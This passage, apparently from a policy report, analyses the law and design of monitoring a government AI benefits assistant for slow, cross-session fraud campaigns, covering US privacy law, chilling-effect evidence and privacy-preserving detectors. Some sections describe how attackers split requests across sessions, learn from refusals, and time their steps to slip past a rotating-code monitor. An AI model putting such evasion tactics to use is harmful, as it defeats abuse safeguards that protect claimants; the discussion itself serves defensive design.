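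On the present evidence, this monitor would probably be unlawful in the EU without a specific law, and might well be unlawful even with one. Britain's looser rule on reusing data would remove one obstacle, but the agency would still have to show that reading everyone's questions is necessary. The agency would do better to look for the fraud ring in the claims. Forty claimants with different names who share a bank account are suspicious whatever they asked the assistant, and the agency needs the account numbers anyway to pay them.

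## What United States law allows

American federal law depends much more on how an agency looks up information than on why it wants the information or whether it needs it, which are the questions European courts ask. The main law, the Privacy Act of 1974, attaches most of its duties to a "system of records", a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or by a number, symbol or other identifier assigned to that person. An agency that finds the same information in some other way can avoid most of those duties.

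As a result, the Act seems to cover Magnet, which keeps a few bits per account, but oddly may not cover most of what a cross-account detector does when it keeps the wording of everyone's questions and searches it by similarity. No court seems to have ruled on either kind of detector, so the argument rests on older cases about paper files, grant applications and guns.

### Looking records up by name

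The Privacy Act (*Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 552a*) protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so someone asking a federal AI assistant about an asylum claim may have few rights under it. The Act also doesn't cover state governments, which means it doesn't apply to California's AskCA.

Courts have read the word "retrieved" literally. Wanda Henke applied three times for grants from a Commerce Department programme and wanted to see the reviewers' comments. Staff could have typed her name into a database, found her application numbers and pulled the paper files, but in practice they didn't search that way. In *Wanda Henke, Appellee, v. United States Department of Commerce*, Wald (1996) held for the federal appeals court in Washington that records count as retrieved by name only if the agency actually retrieves them that way, even if it could do so.

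The Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) describes a similar ruling from 2013 about a federal database for tracing guns. Staff search it by entering details of the gun, not the owner, so the court held that it wasn't a system of records.

Magnet easily meets the test because, each time an account finishes a session, the program has to use an identifier to retrieve that account's row of bits and merge the new row into it. The online stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues built instead finds the cluster nearest to a new request, without using anyone's name or account number. OMB's guidance on the Act, which Wald quotes, gives the example of an agency that holds personal details about company officers but looks them up only by company or type of firm. OMB does not consider those details part of a system of records. A cluster of questions about savings rules is indexed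 in much the same way.

On this reading, an agency that keeps four bits of data about a claimant must publish a notice and generally let her see and correct them. If it instead keeps part of her question about leaving a violent husband, it does not have to do either, as long as it never looks the question up under her name.

### How large the gap is

The argument is weaker for a service with logins. Fraud staff can do little with a suspicious cluster of questions until they know who wrote them. They would probably use the session identifiers to find the accounts and then open all the other conversations in those accounts. Finding a name from text may not count as retrieval by identifier, but opening those other conversations would. Wald warned that when an agency compiles information about people mainly to investigate them, "even a few retrievals" by name may be enough to create a system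 of records.

Several other rules limit the gap:

- Courts have held that information from a system of records stays protected after an agency copies it elsewhere. If staff already looked up conversations by user, moving pieces of them into clusters wouldn't free the agency to disclose them.
- The appeals court in Washington allows people to sue over an inaccurate record that led to a decision against them, even if the record wasn't in a system of records.
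- Some courts require agencies to put records they use against someone into a system of records, so that the person can see and correct them.
- Judges have warned agencies not to file records in a different way just to avoid the Act. However, an agency that chose clusters because attackers keep changing accounts would have an honest reason.

The E-Government Act of 2002 also requires a privacy impact assessment before an agency buys or builds a system that handles information in identifiable form, however the agency retrieves that information. People type their names and addresses into chat boxes, so a cross-account detector would probably need an assessment. But an assessment doesn't give people the right to see what the agency holds about them.

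A 2007 law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 2000ee–3*, requires agencies to report to Congress on "data mining", meaning pattern-based searches for signs of terrorism or crime that don't start from a named person. The reports must explain how the agency decides that a pattern is suspicious, how well the program works and how it affects privacy. The public would want the same information about a cross-account detector. But the law exempts searches whose only purpose is to detect fraud, waste or abuse in a government program, or to protect a government computer system, so monitoring a benefits assistant for fraud would usually be exempt.

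The gap is therefore widest for an anonymous service that automatically refuses suspicious requests and never tries to find out who sent them. A mistaken flag does less harm there than in a fraud investigation, but the service still reads and stores everyone's questions.

OMB could narrow the gap without waiting for Congress, for example by telling agencies to treat clustered conversations as a system of records, but its record on AI isn't encouraging. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges identified by an expert panel and found that it did not fully address eight of them. The guidance also didn't specify which privacy risks agencies should consider when writing their AI policies. GAO recommended that OMB fix these problems by issuing new guidance or helping agencies share what works. OMB provided no comments on the draft. GAO also repeated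 an older warning that changes in technology have left parts of the 1974 Act inadequate.

### Public notices and "routine uses"

An agency with a system of records must describe it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must say whose records the system holds, what kinds of records they are, how long the agency keeps them, who uses them and how people can ask for their own. The agency must publish any new use of the records at least 30 days in advance and invite comments. When it asks people for information, it must also tell them the main purpose.

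An agency running Magnet would therefore have to reveal publicly that it keeps a tally for each account. It could refuse to show people their own tallies by claiming an exemption for investigatory material, but if it denied someone a benefit because of that material, it would generally have to disclose the material to them.

The notice matters most when the agency discloses the records. The Act forbids an agency to disclose a record from the system without the person's written consent, with about a dozen exceptions. Staff may see records they need for their work. Another agency may obtain records for law enforcement if its head asks in writing and specifies which part it wants. The agency may also disclose records for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which it collected them.

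The GDPR also uses the word "compatible", but American agencies have more freedom to decide what it covers because they write their own lists of routine uses. A benefits agency might list "detecting fraud in federal programmes" and then send chat records to other agencies without asking anyone. A court could find that use incompatible with answering people's questions, but only if somebody sued. Experts on GAO's panel warned that routine uses could let agencies use data with AI more extensively than intended.

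### Records of politics and religion

One part of the Act limits cross-account detectors more than Magnet. An agency may not keep a record describing how someone exercises First Amendment rights, which include free speech, religion and protest. The exceptions are records that a statute or the person expressly authorises, and records relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity.

This rule applies even outside a system of records. A 1980 case established this after an agency videotaped a meeting between staff and a personnel officer about changes to the staff's jobs, then kept the tape in an envelope with no name on it. According to the Justice Department, the appeals court in Washington held that collecting such a record could by itself break the law.

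People will ask a government assistant how to get a protest permit or whether their mosque must pay tax, and some will add what they think of the president. Magnet's bits wouldn't record any of this unless fraud staff put something political on the list, but the online stateful monitor could keep the actual words. Someone who asks about a protest permit has agreed to receive an answer, not to have the question stored for comparison with other people's, though the agency might argue that typing it authorised the record. The law enforcement exception is a better defence if the agency is investigating a particular fraud, but it is harder to apply to a scan of everybody.

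### Before an agency cuts a benefit

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 amended the Privacy Act to control comparisons of large sets of records. If a match suggests that someone isn't entitled to a benefit, the agency generally can't stop or reduce the payments until it has independently verified the information. It must also tell the person what it found and give them time to contest it, usually 30 days. These steps would guard against mistakes like those in Michigan's MiDAS system.

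Verification means checking specific facts, such as how much money someone had and whether and when they could actually use it. A flag from a chat is rarely based on such a fact, so staff would have to investigate the claim itself.

The protection also has large gaps. The law covers comparisons between two federal systems of records, or between one such system and nonfederal records. It exempts most comparisons that an agency makes using only its own systems. If the Social Security Administration ran an assistant and compared its chats with its own benefit files, the 1988 rules wouldn't apply. They would probably apply if another agency ran the assistant and sent Magnet's tallies to Social Security for comparison. Congress has also exempted matches by the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, to look for potential fraud.

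These rules might also not cover a cross-account detector. Comparing its clusters with benefit files doesn't fit the definition if the clusters are neither a system of records nor records from outside the federal government. Constitutional due process and each benefit programme's rules would still require notice in many cases, but the claimant would lose a safeguard that Congress wrote for this situation.

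### Tracking visitors to federal websites

OMB has separate rules on recognising people who return to a federal website. Its 2010 memorandum M-10-22 covers cookies and similar tools that agencies use to measure how people use a site or to customise it.

| What the tool does | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Remembers someone during one visit | Explain the tool and let people opt out |
| Recognises someone on later visits, without collecting personal details | The same |
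| Recognises someone on later visits and collects personal details | Get approval after a public comment period, and let people opt in |

Agencies must still offer comparable information or services to people who refuse. The memorandum also forbids agencies to use these tools to follow people on other websites. Without a visitor's explicit consent, agencies can't share the data with other departments or combine it with personal details to work out what that visitor did online.

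These rules would make a cookie nearly useless for catching slow campaigns, because an abuser could opt out. The agency could argue that the rules don't cover a cookie it uses only for security, since the memorandum is about measurement and customisation and exempts authorised law enforcement. That argument would be harder to make for Login.gov's persistent browser code, which the service attaches to its analytics.

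### When the government runs the service

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA) limits who may intercept or disclose electronic messages, but it leaves commercial AI providers considerable freedom to monitor their users. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, lists exceptions for consent, monitoring in the ordinary course of business, and protecting the provider's rights or property. Providers usually rely on their privacy policies for consent, though critics often question whether that is enough. A provider can give conversations to the police in response to proper legal process, such as a warrant, or if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

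When someone uses a government assistant, the government is the other party to the conversation. ECPA lets a party to a communication record it, and it lets a provider pass a message to its intended recipient. An agency therefore doesn't need a warrant to read what people type into its own assistant, and a company running the model for the agency can give it the text. OpenAI, however, would need one of ECPA's exceptions to send the agency a citizen's ChatGPT conversation.

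Police who wanted the conversations would most likely ask the agency for them. The Privacy Act would be the main limit on what the agency could hand over, but most of its restrictions wouldn't apply if the conversations weren't in a system of records. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 might still matter if the supplier kept its own copies and the police went to the supplier, but it isn't settled how that law applies to chatbots.

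The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, probably wouldn't help much either. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected people's location history even though a phone company held it, partly because such records reveal so much. De Mello Barreto argues that AI conversations can expose intimate thoughts even more directly. But people who use a government assistant know that a government service will process their questions, and courts rarely protect information from the party someone chose to give it to. A better argument is that combining months of questions is a search in itself, even if reading each one is not. The German constitutional court took a similar view of police databases, but the argument is untested for American chatbots.

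### Laws that require agencies to keep records

An agency may want to protect privacy by deleting conversations, but the Federal Records Act allows it to destroy federal records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives.

Whether AI material is a federal record depends on how the agency uses it, according to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memo from August 2026. For example, a log of employees' prompts isn't a federal record merely because an AI system retains it, but it becomes one if the security department captures it and uses it to investigate someone. The memo's examples are about employees, and it doesn't specify how to treat the public's chats.

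If the same reasoning applies to citizens, investigating a flag could turn an ordinary conversation into a federal record. If staff copied a conversation into a case file for each of the roughly 36,000 innocent people Magnet flagged in the earlier example, the agency would have to keep those files for as long as its records schedule required. The National Archives lets agencies destroy some records as soon as they no longer need them, if they need them for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial reasons. An agency could ask for a schedule that treats records of mistaken flags this way, but it would need to keep enough evidence for anyone who wanted to appeal.

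The Freedom of Information Act adds another risk, because anyone may ask for an agency's records. The agency can withhold details whose release would clearly invade someone's privacy without good reason, so a journalist wouldn't normally get a named person's chats. But the agency might have to release conversations with the identifying details removed, and free text is hard to anonymise. A question about a rare illness in a small town may identify the person even without a name. The same law could help outsiders find out how often the detector is wrong, if the agency has recorded its errors.

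### The order against information silos

In March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, which aims to find waste, fraud and abuse by "eliminating information silos". It directs agency heads to give designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records, and to let agencies share and combine those records. Stored conversations with a benefits assistant would be unclassified, and searching them for fraud would fit the order's purpose.

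The order applies only as far as the law permits, so it can't override the Privacy Act. But agencies can make more sharing lawful by adding routine uses to their notices, so the list of routine uses in place when someone asks a question in 2026 could change by 2028.

Much of the litigation over access to agency data concerns the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group created in January 2025, rather than the order itself. A central question has been whether DOGE's staff counted as agency employees who needed the records for their work. If so, the agency could give them access without anyone's consent. One appeals judge wrote that privacy law doesn't prevent sharing information with people "whose jobs give them good reason to access it" (Daily Herald). In 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE use Social Security data while a challenge continued (The Jackpot's *DOGE Wins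 at Supreme Court; Conservative Majority Ends Limits on Data Access*).

Later rulings have gone both ways. In March 2026, the government won a case about access to Treasury payment data because the plaintiffs hadn't shown they were challenging a "final agency action", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026). That requirement is procedural, so the ruling is weak evidence of whether the access was proper. Later that month, another judge let unions' privacy claims proceed but rejected their claim that DOGE had exceeded its authority (MLex's *Unions’ case over US DOGE data access survives; authority challenge dismissed* (2026)). In July, a Virginia court refused to dismiss a suit over Treasury and personnel records, according to *Challenge to DOGE’s Unlawful Seizure of Payment System Data Advances* (2026) by EPIC, one of the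 groups involved.

Even judges have struggled to find out who had access. In a case about HHS and the Department of Labor, Judge John Bates thought the arrangement was unlikely to violate the Privacy Act, but he couldn't be sure because both departments had refused to say how many DOGE-affiliated workers they currently employed (Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*). A citizen would presumably find it even harder to learn who had read a chat log.

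On 22 June 2026, in the ruling most relevant to linked records, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ordered DOGE and several agencies to stop centralising citizens' data through SAVE, a database for checking citizenship and immigration status. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Voter Info Centralization Blocked as Privacy Breach* (2026), she held that the government's changes to SAVE violated the Privacy Act and two other laws. The case arose from an order on elections, not the one on information silos, but it shows that the Act can still stop agencies from pooling data.

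The Privacy Act's protection would be much less certain for a store of chat text that an agency searched only by similarity. The Act's limits on disclosure apply to records in a system of records, so the agency could argue that they didn't cover the store. Someone who wanted to stop the agency from sharing the text would first have to prove that staff were looking people up by name.

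## Whether monitoring keeps people away from public services

Whatever the law allows, some people won't ask their government a question if they expect someone to hold it against them. Researchers call this a chilling effect. If it is large, monitoring a benefits assistant could do more harm than good, because an honest person who never asks about a benefit may never claim it. People's statements about being watched are a poor guide to their behaviour, so the better evidence comes from how behaviour changed after people learned that a government was watching them or sharing their records.

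### Wikipedia and Google after June 2013

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing National Security Agency documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed that the agency was collecting internet communications on a vast scale. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people then avoided sensitive subjects on Wikipedia. He chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

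Average monthly views fell by about 19% after the disclosures, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. To separate a sudden change from a gradual trend, Penney fitted this model:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 P_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$Y_t$ is the number of views in month $t$. $D_t$ is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, and $P_t$ is the number of months since. $\beta_1$ is the earlier trend, $\beta_2$ is the sudden drop in June 2013, and $\beta_3$ is the change in the trend. The last term is the unexplained variation.

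The results depend heavily on one article. War in Gaza pushed the page on Hamas to 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. With that page included, the sudden drop was over 30%, but views then resumed their slow rise. Without it, the drop was just under 25%, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month. Leaving the page out is reasonable, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on doing so.

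Views of other articles give some idea of how much of the drop had other causes.

| Articles | Sudden drop in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns | 26% | Yes |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | 19%, or 7% after a correction for similarity between neighbouring months | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2% | No |

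Views of the terrorism articles fell further than those of every comparison group, by between 7 and 24 percentage points. Some effect therefore seems likely, but the study can't determine its size precisely. The Boston Marathon bombing in April may also have raised interest in terrorism that spring, which would exaggerate the later fall.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, did a similar study of Google searches. They took 282 search terms in eleven countries and had people rate how sensitive each one was. According to Penney, they found that searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5%. After people on Twitter claimed that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called this a "wild exaggeration" of a small change and noted that searches overall had kept growing.

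According to Priceonomics, Americans in the Google study did not cut back on personally embarrassing searches, such as those for escorts, although users abroad did. Americans seem to have avoided mainly the searches that might get them into trouble with the government. On a benefits assistant, the equivalent questions would be about savings limits and visiting partners.

### Tax returns and immigration enforcement

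In the closest precedent for a government assistant, people gave the IRS information it needed, and the IRS passed it on to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The IRS had long encouraged people living in the United States illegally to file tax returns, which they could do with an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN) if they had no Social Security number. According to Brookings, the IRS said in 2017 that there was "no authorization" to share this data with ICE. In April 2025 the government agreed to share it.

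ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of more than 1.2 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000. Hussein (2026) reported these figures from the Treasury's inspector general in *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*. The inspector general also found that the automated matching had accepted some incomplete or inaccurate addresses as valid.

The courts treated the IRS-ICE data-sharing agreement differently from the procedure the IRS used to carry it out. On 24 February 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to restrict sharing under the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*. Two days later, a district judge ruled that the IRS had broken privacy law in sharing the data of tens of thousands of taxpayers (Bloomberg Tax, *IRS Violated Privacy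 Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms*, 2026). In September, the appeals court unanimously upheld a November 2025 block on the sharing (Bramwell, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*, 2026). It held that the IRS's procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code's requirements, FedScoop reported. ICE says it has not used the data to deport anyone, and a court has barred it from using what it received (Brookings).

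Some accountants who serve immigrants lost many clients. *Worried about exposure to ICE, more immigrants hold off filing taxes* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that a Maryland firm was missing more than 550 regular clients in April 2026, about 15% of its customers. The year before, one preparer in California reported a 7% fall, and filings at a Milwaukee firm dropped by more than half (Latin Times).

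These are a few firms that reporters found, and the data agreement wasn't the only thing that had changed. Some of the Maryland firm's clients had been deported or had left the area. Others had less to gain from filing, because a family can now get the child tax credit only if at least one parent has a Social Security number. Fear of enforcement can also reduce filing even if the IRS doesn't share data. In 2017, when the law still largely prevented the IRS from passing on data, tax preparers in the San Francisco Bay Area reported about 20% fewer people filing with ITINs, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2017).

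The number of tax returns filed nationally has not clearly fallen. By 10 April 2026 the IRS had received 2.8% fewer returns than a year earlier (*Fewer Returns, Bigger Refunds*, 2026), but the gap seems to have closed later. The IRS processed nearly 139 million returns in the 2026 season (Bramwell, *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*, 2026), compared with about 138 million in the 2025 season (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2025).

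These totals could easily hide a large effect on immigrants, though. About 3.8 million returns for 2022 included an ITIN. If 15% of those had not been filed, the national total would have fallen by 570,000, or about 0.4%, which is less than the rise between the two seasons. A yearly count of ITIN returns would show whether filing had fallen, but not why.

The most widely quoted number is a forecast from April 2025, when the Yale Budget Lab estimated that the government could lose between $147 billion and $479 billion in revenue over ten years, with "considerable uncertainty" (Fortune, 2025). The estimate depends on how many people stop filing taxes, so it isn't evidence that they did.

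### Families who avoided benefits

The evidence on benefits is self-reported. In 2020, a federal rule allowed immigration officials to count the use of some benefits against people applying for permanent residence (a green card). In a survey of nearly 1,200 immigrant families, almost a third of low-income families with children said at least one relative had avoided benefits that year because of immigration concerns, according to KERA News' *1 In 3 Low-Income Immigrant Families Opted Out Of Benefits* (2021). They most often avoided food stamps and public health insurance.

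According to a later summary by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (2023), about 25% of adults in families with mixed immigration status had avoided benefits over green card concerns. The figure was 13% in families made up of green card holders and citizens, and 7% in families where everyone was a citizen.

The 7% is surprising because those families had no green card to lose. They may have misunderstood the rule or worried about relatives in other households, and some may have answered carelessly. If the same factors inflated the figure for mixed-status families, the real difference is closer to 18 points than 25, which still means many people went without help. But these families feared being penalised for using a benefit, and asking a chatbot about one is a smaller step. People may fear it less, or not think about the risk at all.

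### What people say about being watched

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (2026) reports that 46% of American adults who knew of immigration enforcement in their community in 2025 worried that officers might approach them or a relative. The figure was 71% in immigrant families and 36% in families whose members were all born in the United States. Concern therefore extends well beyond immigrant families, but few of the American-born families would have had a reason to skip a tax return.

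Surveys can also underestimate the effect. Penney asked 415 people recruited online how likely they would be to avoid each of his 48 topics if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly below the midpoint. Some respondents might react more strongly than they said, because they may not foresee how careful they would become or may not want to admit it to a stranger asking about surveillance.

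Penney also discusses the opposite pattern, the privacy paradox, in which people say they care about privacy but hand over their data anyway. An agency that asked people whether they would mind having their conversations checked would therefore learn something about political support for monitoring, but not much about who would stop using the service.

### Fraud and leaks cost trust too

Defenders of monitoring can point out that a service also loses people's trust when it fails to stop abuse. A pensioner whose payments go to a thief's bank account will trust the service less, even if the agency never looked at his sessions. People who expect their data to leak also have much the same reason to withhold information as people who expect the agency to misuse it.

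It is plausible that monitoring keeps people away from public services, but the evidence is thin. MyChesCo's *National Taxpayer Advocate Reports IRS Progress, Warns of Challenges Ahead* describes long refund delays for victims of identity theft. The delays harm victims, but they aren't evidence that victims trust the IRS less or avoid it, and most people who owe tax have to keep filing anyway.

The claim that people accept data collection with a clear purpose and a limit has better support. For years, millions of ITIN filers gave the federal government their addresses while the IRS assured them that it kept tax data confidential. Many had more to fear from the government than almost anyone else. They also had other reasons to file, since some got refunds and a record of paying tax could help a later application for legal status. Still, it is hard to believe that so many would have filed if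 they had expected ICE to get their addresses.

On this view, people would object least to monitoring that protects them, such as checking whether someone else is using their account. Searching their questions for signs of fraud is harder to present as protection.

### Why later uses matter more to some people

Suppose two honest women want to ask a benefits assistant whether a partner moving in would affect their rent support. A fraud check is the same small nuisance for both. But the second woman's partner has no right to live in the country, and if her question reaches immigration officers in two years, her family could be split up. Even a 1% chance of that might outweigh the benefit. The first woman can ignore this risk. A survey of all users could therefore find that most people are relaxed about monitoring, even while the second woman stays away because of it.

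People can't take back a question they have asked a chatbot if the policy on sharing it later changes. ITIN filers gave the IRS their addresses under one policy, and the IRS later shared them under a new one. Tax returns are protected by their own confidentiality law, but courts enforced it only after ICE had received 47,000 addresses. Someone who knew this might reasonably put little weight on a chatbot's privacy notice, including America.gov's statement that its AI providers keep nothing.

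Other agencies have made similar changes. In December 2025, news broke that airport security was giving passengers' names to ICE, and KFF warned in *About Three in Ten Immigrants Already Report Avoiding Travel* (2025) that this could keep more immigrants from travelling. The IRS's draft tax form for 2026 asks filers whether they are citizens or nationals, or are authorised to work. The Treasury says that this will stop ineligible people from claiming tax credits, but its statement didn't say whether immigration agencies would see the answers (Sweet, *A new Trump proposal would require tax filers to disclose citizenship status*, 2026). Whatever the Treasury's motive, an unauthorised worker would have to disclose their status, commit a felony by lying, or stop filing.

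A fraud check alone is enough to frighten some people, even if no other agency ever sees the result. Parents whom the Dutch state wrongly pursued in the childcare benefits scandal, for example, have good reason to fear one.

The two kinds of detector would leave different data for a later government to reuse. Magnet's bits about tenancy agreements would be nearly useless to an immigration officer, while a cross-account detector's stored text might include a question about an expired visa. But Magnet depends on accounts, and a verified account can be traced to a name and address, which is the information ICE wanted from the IRS. So the second woman might feel safer with an anonymous service that kept her words than with one that identified her but deleted them, provided she left out anything that could identify her.

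### What this leaves open about government assistants

Applying these findings to a government assistant takes some guesswork, because the effect could be smaller or larger than the one Penney found. Wikipedia readers lost very little by skipping an article about dirty bombs, whereas someone about to be evicted badly needs an answer and may ask despite the monitoring. But questions to a benefits assistant describe the person's own life, and the agency reading them can stop their benefits, so monitoring could also deter people more.

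Publicity also matters. People reacted to Snowden's disclosures after weeks of front-page news, but few will read a paragraph about abuse detection in a privacy notice. If use doesn't drop after an agency starts monitoring, people may have accepted the monitoring or may not know about it. If they don't know, the drop would come later, after a scandal.

Even a measured drop in use would be hard to interpret. People who avoid the assistant may ask a commercial chatbot or ring an adviser, and then claim as usual. Others may keep using it but leave out the awkward details. Someone who asks "does it matter who lives with me?" when her real question is about a husband with an expired visa may get a useless answer, and a count of visitors would not show this. Some people will also stay away because they dislike AI or distrust the government that runs the service, regardless of monitoring. TechRadar's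 *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* called the site useful but said its plans to handle passports and Medicare would need "a lot more trust".

An agency could settle part of this question by showing a clear notice about monitoring to a random half of visitors, then comparing how many in each group ask a question, how much detail they give, and how many later claim benefits. If half of visitors normally ask a question, 10,000 people in each group would be enough to reliably detect a fall of two percentage points. But if one visitor in twenty came from an immigrant family, each group would contain only 500 of them, and the agency could miss any fall smaller than about nine points. The agency would also need to identify these visitors, and asking about immigration status before they use a benefits assistant would probably drive some of them away.

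## Designs that need less data about citizens

An agency that wants to catch slow campaigns without frightening people away could try to use less data. The obvious methods need a lot. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a detector that searches past questions for a shared goal, and acknowledges that using it would require keeping and searching sensitive histories. Several other designs avoid at least some of this retention and searching, but they all miss some campaigns, and most protect people's privacy only while the agency follows its own rules.

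### Giving abusers less to work with

An agency can prevent some kinds of abuse by limiting what the assistant can access. The chat that explains the rules doesn't need access to anyone's file. If a claimant wants to see or change her own claim, she signs in, and the sign-in service issues a temporary permission for that one file. The file system checks the permission before opening any file, so she can't bring up a neighbour's record however she words her question.

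This design prevents record probing from ordinary accounts instead of detecting it. Registered advisers need access to many files, so the agency would still have to count their lookups. A limit of ten lookups a day would be enough for an adviser who sees eight clients a day, and it would force someone probing 300 strangers' records to take a month.

Limits on the number of questions are less useful here. They would stop an AI agent that opens hundreds of sessions in an afternoon, but any limit high enough for honest users would also allow a slow campaign.

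The agency can check each claim for fraud when it arrives and ignore the questions the claimant asked beforehand. Sun and colleagues list delayed verification among the measures that might help against attackers whose identities can't be linked. Their results also show that refusing suspicious questions can backfire, because each refusal gives the attacker information. An attacker who learned from which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who stuck to a fixed plan. Rejecting a false claim also gives the fraudster information, but each attempt takes longer and requires a name and a bank account.

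The agency stores only its ordinary claim records and a few counters, and it can identify claimants because it has to pay them. The remaining risk is mostly abuse through stolen logins and convincing forgeries. The assistant is less convenient, since a claimant has to sign in to find out why her payment fell.

### Keeping findings under a changing code

If the agency still wants an account-level detector, it can keep Magnet's bits under a code that changes on a schedule:

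1. The sign-in service computes a code from the account number and a secret key, and sends the detector only the code.
2. After each session, the detector updates the row of bits for that code and deletes the text.
3. If a row reaches the threshold, the detector sends the code back to the sign-in service, which can work out whose it is.
4. At the end of the period, the sign-in service destroys the key and creates another.

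Someone who stole the detector's database would get only rows of bits without names. Anyone who has both the key and the list of accounts can identify people until every copy of the key is destroyed.

The cost is that the detector can't add up evidence across a change of code. Take the invented list of four components for a false rent claim, with a flag at three, and suppose that a schemer obtains one component every 14 days, finishing after six weeks. Magnet can flag the account only if three components fall under the same code. If the gap between components is $g$ days, three of them take $2g$ days to collect, so a code that lasts $P$ days can catch the campaign only when

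$$2g < P$$

Even then, if the code lasts longer than the whole campaign, the schemer escapes only when the code changes between the second and third components, leaving two under each code. If the change falls on a random day, the chance of that is $g/P$, which for a 90-day code is $14/90$, or about 16%.

| Code changes every | Chance of catching the six-week campaign | Gap between components that always escapes |
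|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 13% | 15 days or more |
| 90 days | 84% | 45 days or more |
| 180 days | 92% | 90 days or more |
| 365 days | 96% | about six months or more |

A schemer who knew when the code changed could collect two components the day before and two the day after, so each account's code should change on its own secret date. The agency could also run two 90-day codes at once, starting 45 days apart. Any three components collected within 45 days would then be recorded together under at least one code, so the six-week campaign would never escape detection. But each session would update one row under each code, and anyone who logged the update times could use them to link old codes to new ones.

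Clearing the bits every 90 days would make the agency forget as effectively as changing the code would. The code adds protection only during those 90 days, and only if the people who run the detector can't get the key.

A row of bits can also be more sensitive than its size suggests. Isak and Dressman propose adapting Magnet to notice users whose delusions or personal crises are getting worse. That might help someone, but a government database with even a few bits on each citizen's mental state would be alarming. An outside body should therefore approve what goes on the list and how long the agency keeps the results.

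Changing the code protects privacy much less if the agency keeps the text. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to match anonymous conversations to older ones from known users. They allowed their method to falsely match 10% of people it had never seen. At that setting, it correctly identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of users of coding assistants and up to about 10% of users of a general chatbot. Software that rewrote the prompts to hide names and writing style made almost no difference.

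The coding figure comes from only about 30 people, and the general chatbot is more like a benefits assistant. But people may be easier to match when they keep mentioning the same landlord, illness and children. Linking is also getting easier. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models can connect pseudonymous online accounts to real people at scale, using only publicly available models and standard services.

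### Studying groups instead of people

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to learn how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. A program turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones, and a model then writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, another model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

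In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a month would pay roughly $4,900 a month.

Clio has also caught abuse that a single-session filter misses. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff traced the group to a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed.

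However, Anthropic found these accounts with some of Clio's privacy protections switched off. For safety work, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. This is hard to avoid, because a minimum of 50 accounts would hide a fraud ring of 40 as well as the honest people it protects. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, so one person working patiently on a scheme would probably go unnoticed even without a minimum.

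An agency could still use the full protections to learn which questions confuse people, or whether a new kind of abuse is common enough to matter. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company has since let three outside research groups work this way. Each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and saw only the grouped results. Anthropic found the privacy reviews slow and expensive. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

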